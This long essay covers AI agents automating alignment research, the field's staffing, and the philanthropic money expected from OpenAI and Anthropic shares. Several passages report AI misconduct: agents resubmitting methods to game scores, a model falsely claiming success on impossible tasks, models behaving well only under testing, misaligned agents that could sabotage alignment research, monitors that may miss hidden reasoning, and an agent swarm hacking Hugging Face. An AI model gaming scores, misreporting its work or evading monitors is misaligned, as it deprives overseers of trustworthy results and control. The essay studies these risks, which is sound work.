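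AI labour might also shorten serial work, which adding more people can't do. If a theoretical step takes years mainly because one person has to read, think and try things out, a faster agent could finish it sooner, though it can't speed up a slow experiment.

### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence that agents can do useful alignment work comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak", obeying instructions hidden in a document, and reward hacking (exploiting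 a flaw in how a task is scored).

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results, so they could build on one another's work. They could not use test questions as training data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

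For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The evaluation disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

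According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour under Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to bring out misconduct.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. These figures overstate the agents' advantage because they compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%.

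Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans had a single attempt and never saw a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it a little. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so a zero on one test makes the whole score zero, and a researcher who could see the results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of many quick attempts than of who has better ideas.

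Each agent in those attempts cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A full run by five agents cost at most about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used to train the models and the work of the people who built and checked the tests.

In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. So agents may not need experienced people to suggest methods for problems like these. But every agent had read the human literature, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy were versions of one published technique. The result is only weak evidence about problems for which nobody has published a promising technique.

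Anthropic also ran an experiment closer to the hoped-for case, in which each model aligns the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the same kind of audit both guided Sonnet's work and scored it. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, so the experiment can't show whether a model could align one far more capable than itself.

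### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about how to control a language model's persona, a subject close to alignment. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale.

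They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, which nine out of eleven collaborators had predicted they couldn't do. Their first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments and never went back. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims instead of rethinking the research. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

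Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Chen and colleagues have a possible bias in the other direction, since Anthropic sells the model they tested. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, though that model used its whole budget in just over two days.

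Experiments from October 2026 support the same conclusion. In a benchmark described in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a scientist proposes a follow-up to an existing paper and lists the conditions it must meet. Agents readily produced work that looked like a paper, but none of it met the scientists' conditions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how benchmarks are created and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. This matters because Chen and colleagues leave the choice of benchmarks to people. *ReSI* (2026) builds on their experiment with a loop that looks for a model's weaknesses and tries to correct them, but each change still has to pass a test that people set in advance.

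These results may not hold for long. In July Anthropic judged that its new model, Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its own research scientists and engineers. By November the company said it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). For now, agents are good at finding methods that raise a given score but poor at working out what to measure to answer an open question.

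### What a better score leaves open

Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can write a test for it. The failures that worry Yudkowsky and Soares may not exist yet in any model, or may be too rare for any test to detect. In either case, the agents have nothing to improve.

Other failures might appear only when a model works alone for days. Chen's agents could try about 150 methods on each failure because each attempt took half an hour of training. If every attempt took two days to train and test, five agents would complete a total of five attempts in the same period. Chen and colleagues suspect that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

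A high score also doesn't show whether a model has become honest or only behaves well where people test it. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, from ordinary production models. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment. Chen's team also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training for other tasks, which commercial models undergo.

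The ten fixes still have value, because sycophancy and jailbreaks cause harm now and each problem that agents take over frees people for harder ones. But the fixes give little reason to be more optimistic if the hard part of alignment is, as some think, a question nobody can yet state precisely.

### People who can judge the results

If AI labour is cheap and judgement is scarce, judgement limits progress. In an invented project, running experiments takes 80% of the time, and deciding what they mean and what to do next takes the other 20%. Agents that make the first part 100 times faster speed up the whole project by a factor of

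$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/100} \approx 4.8,$$

and no number of further agents can take it beyond five. Doubling the number of people who can do the judging could take it to nearly ten, if they can divide the work between them. Something like this is already happening at Anthropic, which reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human.

AI labour therefore makes it less urgent to recruit people who run experiments and more urgent to recruit experienced researchers who can choose problems and recognise a wrong answer. Organisations already struggle to find these researchers, who take the longest to train.

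Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, reaches a similar view of priorities. He thinks automating alignment experiments requires much the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so it will happen without special effort from the safety field. Conceptual work, such as deciding what to measure, is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress, so he would put effort into that instead.

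The main argument against relying on automation is that people may accept wrong results without noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical series of agents in which each generation helps to show that the next is safe to use. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, this could end in a convincing but mistaken judgement that a dangerous system is safe. Researchers can't test the system by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and people are bad at judging how much that evidence proves.

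Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. And because copies of one model share the same blind spots, a thousand studies may provide much less evidence than they appear to. For example, if three independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all three miss it, the overall chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, fifty times higher.

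This argument is about future systems, and nobody has measured how often such errors get through. Current models do misreport their work. GPT-5.5 claimed success in 29% of cases when given programming tasks that were impossible to complete, though people caught those claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which honestly reported that their ideas had failed. The AI reviewers in that experiment also found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so it's unclear whether they could have recognised a good one.

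### Trusting the systems that do the work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith lists three ways that automating this research could fail. If the agents doing the research are misaligned, they could sabotage it, and the field would be relying on the systems it is supposed to be checking. The research could also fail because people can't evaluate it properly, or because nobody gives it enough time, computing power and staff.

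Oversight already depends heavily on AI. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. In Chen's experiment, Opus 4.8 monitored agents that also ran on Opus 4.8. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that later models might not.

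One reply is to start with research that people can check by experiment or proof, and use the results to make it safer to automate the rest. This is reasonable, but errors could build up. If each of five handovers from one generation of AI systems to the next has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is only about 77%.

Non-profits and other outsiders may also be unable to rent the strongest models for their own alignment research, however much money they have, because they need a company's permission. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of the version it sold, Fable 5. Its sister model, Mythos 5, was not publicly available in June, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI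 agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its internal models. But the groups will use this access to assess OpenAI's own systems and safeguards.

### Using theory as a filter

Resolution argues that theory would make automated research easier to check. Agents can produce far more ideas than people can examine, and a proof, or even a rough attempt at one, can rule out a bad idea that an experiment would not have caught. The organisation thinks this has only recently become practical, because coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025 and models have since begun to settle open problems in mathematics.

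Adding a theoretical check to experiments could greatly reduce the number of methods people have to examine. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 methods, of which ten work, and an experiment passes all ten along with a tenth of the others. About 109 methods survive, and 9% of them work. If a theoretical check then passes the ten good methods and a tenth of the remaining bad ones, about 20 survive, and half of them work.

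That calculation assumes that errors in theory and experiment are unrelated. If both rest on the same wrong idea of what a safe system is, the second check adds very little. Resolution says that its proofs will be about simplified cases, so none will justify full confidence. It also suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. Cotton-Barratt's point about conceptual work applies here too, because an agent has no test for whether it has found the right definition.

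Resolution takes these objections seriously. Two of its founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and the organisation says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. Its plan makes most sense as a way to make a few good theorists more productive. For the small part of the field that works on theory, this could matter more than any number of new recruits who can only run experiments.

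### Alignment's share of AI labour

The same agents also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Paul Christiano now expects AI capabilities to progress much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Alignment research may therefore have more AI labour but less time before more powerful AI arrives.

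A hypothetical AI industry uses 1,000 agent-years of labour a year, 10% of it on alignment and the rest on capabilities. A dangerous system is 9,000 agent-years of capabilities work away. Total labour then grows tenfold.

| | Alignment labour per year | Years until the deadline | Alignment labour by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tenfold growth, share stays at 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
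| Tenfold growth, share falls to 5% | 500 | 0.95 | about 470 |

Although alignment gets ten times as much labour per year in the second row, it gets no more in total. With $C$ agent-years of capabilities work left and a share $s$ for alignment, the total is

$$C \times \frac{s}{1-s},$$

which does not depend on how much labour there is. Doubling the share to 20% would raise the total to 2,250.

The example is too pessimistic if something else, such as a shortage of chips for training, holds capabilities back. If the deadline stayed ten years away, tenfold growth would give alignment 10,000 agent-years at the old share and 5,000 at the halved one. The example is too optimistic if alignment needs slow experiments or human judgement, because one year allows far less of either than ten. A hundred human researchers would do 1,000 researcher-years of work in the first row but only 100 in the second,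 and recruits who need two years of training would arrive after the deadline. Automation can thus make recruitment matter less by leaving too little time for it, even if alignment needs people.

AI companies make most of the decisions about how to divide AI agents' work between alignment and capabilities, under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's unfulfilled plans for its Superalignment team suggest how the share promised to alignment can shrink. Outsiders can't easily tell what that share is now, because companies report on their use of agents voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures. A government could set a minimum share for alignment or slow capabilities work.

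Donors can add to the share from outside, at a surprisingly low price. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. Running a twentieth of that number, 1,500, all year at Chen's $4 an hour would cost about $53 million, not counting the chips needed for experiments. Coefficient Giving expects to commit around twenty times that much this year. Money is therefore unlikely to stop the field from using AI labour on this scale. The field would have more trouble getting permission to use the best models, and finding enough people to give 1,500 agents worthwhile problems and notice when their answers are wrong.

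## Forecasts of when money and people will arrive

Finding those people takes time, so it would help to know how many will join the field over the next few years and how much money will be available to pay them. Forecasts of headcount have been fairly accurate so far, but forecasts of funding have often been badly wrong, in one case within weeks.

### Earlier forecasts and what happened

In his first count, in 2022, McAleese projected that the field could have 1,000 technical researchers by the end of the decade. Starting from about 300, the field would have to grow about 19% a year, reaching about 500 researchers by 2025. He counted about 600 in 2025, so the projection looks slightly too low. But if he missed many people in 2022, the field has grown more slowly than his counts suggest, and he expected slightly too much growth. Either way, the error was small enough that a training programme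 could reasonably have planned around his projection.

A programme that planned around funding forecasts could have gone bankrupt. FTX's collapse removed more than half of the fund in Cook and Corlouer's model within weeks of the model's publication, and Berger's cautious forecast of Coefficient Giving's AI spending in 2026 lasted only two months. Dai's prediction that money would be plentiful and capable people scarce has held up better, since leaders in the field said much the same in February 2026. But he predicted this for a time when the danger had become obvious and gave no date, so it didn't help people who lost their grants in November 2022.

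The number of researchers is easier to forecast than the amount of funding because it depends on hundreds of separate careers, and training takes long enough that the total can't change much in a year. Most of the funding has come from a few fortunes, so one bankruptcy or one couple's change of plan can halve or double it. The next wave of funding should come from more donors, but most of them own shares in the same two companies.

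### Ransohoff's $37 billion

The forecast that most people now quote comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She called her calculations napkin maths.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $850 billion in May, so the foundation's stake was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic was worth $900 billion. She assumed that its seven founders owned 13% of it and would give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, which comes to about $90 billion. For gifts by Anthropic's employees, she raised someone else's estimate of $20–40 billion to $60 billion, because it was made when the company was worth much less. The total is $370 billion. If the donors spend a tenth of it each year, charities will receive an extra $37 billion a year.

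She reached the top of her range, roughly $100 billion, by assuming that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so her range would add 6–17% to that total.

Six months later, some of her inputs can be checked. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). That is about 9% of the company, well below the 13% in her estimate, but the company was also worth two-thirds more than in May, so the two errors partly cancelled.

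| Source of money | Ransohoff, May 2026 | At the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | $220 billion (May value kept) |
| Anthropic's founders | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | $60 billion | $66 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | not yet announced | $70 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $468 billion |
| A tenth of the total | $37 billion a year | $47 billion a year |

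Her estimate of the assets was reasonable and, if anything, low. It is much more doubtful that a tenth of those assets will reach charities each year.

### Three promises from Anthropic

The founders' pledge is the largest of Anthropic's three promises and the least binding. In the filing for its share sale, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided how much to give in any year, or to whom, and they could use charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. (A donor-advised fund is an account that gives donors an immediate tax deduction when they pay in and lets them recommend gifts later.) Sataua explains that the seven founders control just over half of the shareholders' votes through a special share, and that each keeps a say in how to cast them after giving away as much as 98% of their own shares. They therefore have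 one less reason than most founders to delay giving.

Anthropic gives its employees a strong incentive to pledge shares to charity. It adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. About half of the staff take part. The news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes cites, estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. The figure in the table scales this estimate down to a price of $83 a share.

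Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. The founders can't spend this money on themselves, but Anthropic alone decides when to spend it and has not announced a timetable. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. The next increase would come at about $124.50 a share.

### What the shares will be worth

The three promises together cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. That is three times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. By 27 November they had fallen as low as $73, according to onvista's *Anthropic* (2026). The promised shares lost about $115 billion in value between the first trade and that low.

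The share price could fall again when other shareholders become free to sell. Only about a tenth of Anthropic's shares can be traded now. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates in the prospectus when more can be sold. On one of them, next spring, up to 3 billion more shares could become available at once. That is also when many employees can first make large gifts, so they may have to choose between giving at a poor price and waiting for a better one. The price could also rise a great deal. At the end of November it was 226 times the company's yearly profit per share, which makes sense only if investors expect profits to grow enormously.

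### How much donors give each year

Ransohoff chose 10% a year because American foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. Sceptics think new donors will give much more slowly. In a public conversation with Berger in July 2026 (Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*), the political theorist Rob Reich said wealthy people had given away only about 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth, even after very public promises.

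The best-known promise is the Giving Pledge of 2010, in which some of the world's richest people promised to give away most of their fortunes. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, call the follow-through "underwhelming". They run organisations that hope to receive or direct such donations, so they have an interest in urging donors to give quickly, but other evidence supports them. Sakaue, Lewis-LaMonica and colleagues (2024) found that only about half of even the 25 most generous Americans had given away more than 20% of their wealth. A philanthropy adviser writing in Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, then donor-advised funds, then MacKenzie Scott's donations, and expects AI money to be less transformative than people think.

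The payout rate of donor-advised funds is poor evidence against the sceptics because it is an average. If one donor in five empties their account and the other four give nothing, the rate is 20%. Reich pointed out that the industry doesn't publish figures for each fund. Allardice and Goldberg add that a substantial part of what these funds pay out goes to other donor-advised funds.

Reich also gave the best reason to expect faster giving this time. People who think AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to hold on to their money for twenty, and those who worry about catastrophe have even less. He wondered whether they would act on their beliefs. According to Reich, the OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is an early sign. That is less than half a per cent of its stake at the May valuation, whereas Ransohoff's 10% would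 require $22 billion a year. Associated Press (2026) reported in March that the foundation was still appointing the people who would run its programmes. Its giving will probably increase once they are in place, but it would have to increase more than twentyfold to match the forecast.

### When the money can move

Most of the Anthropic money is not yet available, because many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring, according to an Associated Press story on KSL. The restriction on this group ends at the latest 180 days after the prospectus, in mid-May 2027. After the early opportunities to sell, most staff must also set the date and price of any sale in advance, and Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many must do so 60 days ahead.

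The founders have to wait longer. They can transfer up to 29% of their shares from the spring, and the rest from November 2027 at the latest.

Suppose an employee gives shares in June 2027 and the money reaches a research organisation that autumn. The organisation hires over the winter, and its recruits take one to two years to become useful, so they are doing good work by 2029 or early 2030. If AGI arrives in 2032, the gift buys two or three years of their work. If the employee instead puts the shares in a donor-advised fund and takes three years to decide where the money should go, the recruits become useful at about the time AGI arrives. Spending a late gift on experienced researchers and computing power could produce research sooner, but others with late money would be competing for them.

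### What fraction goes to alignment

Alignment will have to compete with other good causes for money, and some of them can spend billions more easily than alignment can. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes proposals to fund new vaccines for diseases that affect the world's poorest people, and an argument that charities could use $50 billion a year effectively. KSL quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that at least one Anthropic founder will soon give to a savings programme for American children.

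Anthropic's plans for giving seem to focus on causes other than alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge as an answer to the concentration of wealth. When the company announced the Public Benefit Fund, it mentioned large donations to traditional charities and payments to particular groups of people, and gave the effects of AI on jobs as an example, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Its other commitments announced this year include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for fellowships at non-profits, $50 million for charities around San Francisco and $40 million for a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these four is for alignment research, although Anthropic pays its own alignment researchers and has contributed to the UK's Alignment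 Project.

Employees may choose differently from their employer, since many of them joined because they worry about AI. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety, but he expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like his. He says the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about half of the new money, will make its own choices. If 40% of the Anthropic money followed Coefficient Giving's example and half of that went to AI safety in the broad sense, AI safety would get a fifth of the Anthropic money, or about a tenth of the total if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing. Alignment research would get only part of that.

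Berger, who is better placed than almost anyone to know, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation would become, because the donors are individuals who have not yet decided.

### A low case and a high case

The two cases below illustrate how the unknowns combine in a typical year after large grants begin. They are not forecasts. The low case halves the value of both companies, and the high case raises it by half. The giving rates are Reich's upper figure for past donors and Ransohoff's 10%. The shares of giving that go to alignment and the starting dates are guesses.

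| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic share price | $40 | $125 |
| Anthropic commitments | $120 billion | $375 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $110 billion | $330 billion |
| Given away each year | 1.5% | 10% |
| Total given each year | $3.5 billion | $70 billion |
| Share for alignment | 2% | 10% |
| Money for alignment each year | $70 million | $7 billion |
| Large grants begin | 2030 | Autumn 2027 |

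Alignment gets a hundred times as much money in the high case as in the low case. In the low case, it gets less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year, and recruits who need two years of training become useful in 2032. In the high case, it gets more than ten times ChinaTalk's highest estimate of what Western philanthropists now give to all of AI safety.

The yearly giving rate accounts for a factor of nearly seven in this range, alignment's share of the donations for a factor of five, and the share price for a factor of about three. The donors' first few large grants will be much more informative than daily reports of the share price.

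Outcomes could be worse or better than these. A founder can withdraw a pledge, and shares can become worthless, as FTX's did. But donors who expected AGI in 2030 might try to spend half of their money before then.

### Too much money for too few organisations

American charity as a whole could absorb the high case. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* reports that it grew by $30 billion last year and argues that an extra $50 billion will not be hard to spend. In alignment research, however, $7 billion would pay for nearly 8,000 people, even at Resolution's level of funding of roughly $900,000 per person per year. At its recent rate of growth, the whole technical safety field would have about 1,200 people in 2028. Funders would have to spend most of the money on computing power or hold it until the field had more people.

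In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries about what happens if donors to political advocacy don't wait. Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups that can take large sums, and most of them have the same strategy. When two members of Congress drafted a law that would have created federal safety rules but overridden many state AI laws, these groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht thinks this will discourage politicians who care about safety but disagree with the groups about other things. If new millionaires give large sums to the same few groups, he expects opponents to organise against them, and perhaps politicians to avoid the whole subject. If the millionaires hold back, their money does nothing. He would rather donors started a variety of groups before the money arrives.

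He admits that he liked the draft law, so part of his complaint is that the groups opposed something he wanted. But he also points out that heavy spending by the AI industry in recent months made candidates reluctant to talk about AI at all, and safety donors could easily have the same effect.

Research grants are less likely to provoke a backlash because they don't fund attack advertisements. A research group can still harm itself badly by accepting five times its budget, for example if it hires more people than it can supervise. Donors' preferences make this more likely. Reich finds that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, want to spend it all in their lifetimes, and don't want a large staff. They can usually have only two of the three. Donors can avoid this trade-off by giving through an organisation such as Coefficient Giving, but it is already short of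 staff to investigate grants. If many donors do this at once, their money will have to wait too.

### Alarm as a trigger

Some people expect money and talent to arrive after a frightening event, whatever happens to share prices. One candidate for such an event came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Resignations at AI companies followed in the autumn.

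Philanthropic funding increased after the attack. Coefficient Giving made a burst of grants in August, only weeks later, and the attack may have influenced some of them. But in May, two months before the attack, the organisation was already expecting this year's large increase, and it gave other reasons for speeding up. August's total is therefore weak evidence that alarm leads funders to give more.

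There is no good evidence yet about applications. People who applied to MATS for the summer of 2026 almost certainly did so before the attack, so their number is evidence only that interest was already high. Comparing that number with applications to cohorts recruited after the attack would be much more useful. Resignations don't add researchers to the field, and they remove some if no outside organisation hires the people who left.

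AI companies changed their behaviour more visibly. OpenAI brought in outside groups to analyse the attack, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later promised outsiders closer access to their work. An actual slowdown would give alignment research more time, and these steps could make it better informed, but they add few researchers.

Only governments could outspend the new donors, and an alarmed government might do so. The UK government has not announced another round of the Alignment Project, though staff departures may explain this better than a lack of concern. In September Berger told Smith that government AI institutes in several countries had found it hard to keep staff. A government that wanted to fund research in response to an emergency would first have to rebuild the team that chooses the projects.

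Alarm also did not stop investors from funding more AI. Four months after the attack, they bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest share sale on record, at a price above the range the company had first suggested. Nearly all of the money went to the company. The total is about 80 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year.

It is too early to conclude that the July attack failed to bring in money and researchers. Someone who decided to change career after reading about it might apply for a fellowship this winter, start next summer and publish something in 2028. But the attack does not look like the start of the sudden influx that would justify waiting. Nobody died in it, and a worse incident might have a much larger effect, but relying on one is an obvious risk.

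### Preparing without a date

Redwood Research is a good example of what early money can buy. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Eight months later, when OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Redwood was one of the two main groups it called. No amount of money could have created a group with the same expertise in the weeks after the attack.

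An organisation can build capacity early without hiring everyone early. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. One constraint was the supply of phones, which cost about $15 each, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for many more of them. An alignment organisation could similarly ask what it would run out of first if its budget rose fivefold. Most would probably run out of people who can supervise others. Supervisors take years to train and are useful even if the budget never rises.

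This kind of preparation can be worthwhile even if the sceptics are probably right. Suppose an organisation spends six staff-years over three years training extra supervisors and planning its expansion. If a large grant then arrives, 40 recruits can start useful work a year sooner, a gain of 40 staff-years. The preparation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the grant is more than 15%.

A small project with a credible larger version is cheaper to prepare than a large project, and may be a better choice when nobody knows how much money is coming. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* instead urges people to prepare large projects before the money arrives. Funders can keep a list of proposals that reviewers have already checked, as the Alignment Project did, so they can spend unexpected money straight away. They can also make part of a grant depend on hiring, as Coefficient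 Giving did for Resolution.

Applicants can prepare similarly by getting to know the people new donors will ask for advice. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that his contacts with philanthropic advisers were perhaps more important than his contacts with the couple of Anthropic employees he had met.

Reserves protect against the opposite surprise, a sudden loss of funding. An organisation with a year's costs in the bank can keep its staff if a donor's shares collapse, and can hire good people whom organisations without reserves have to let go. It shouldn't keep this reserve in AI shares, which would fall at the same time as its donors' wealth. A large funder has a better case for holding some AI shares, because they are likely to be worth most if AI progresses quickly, when the deadline is closest and it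 most needs to spend. But it has to sell them early enough to fund research before the deadline.

How large a reserve should be depends on when the funder expects AGI. A funder that expects it in 2029 would waste most of the money it still held in 2028, while one that thinks 2045 is as likely as 2030 needs enough to keep good groups funded through at least one crash. Researchers can't save their time as funders save money, but they can learn to run projects and supervise people, and employers will want those skills even if the money never comes.
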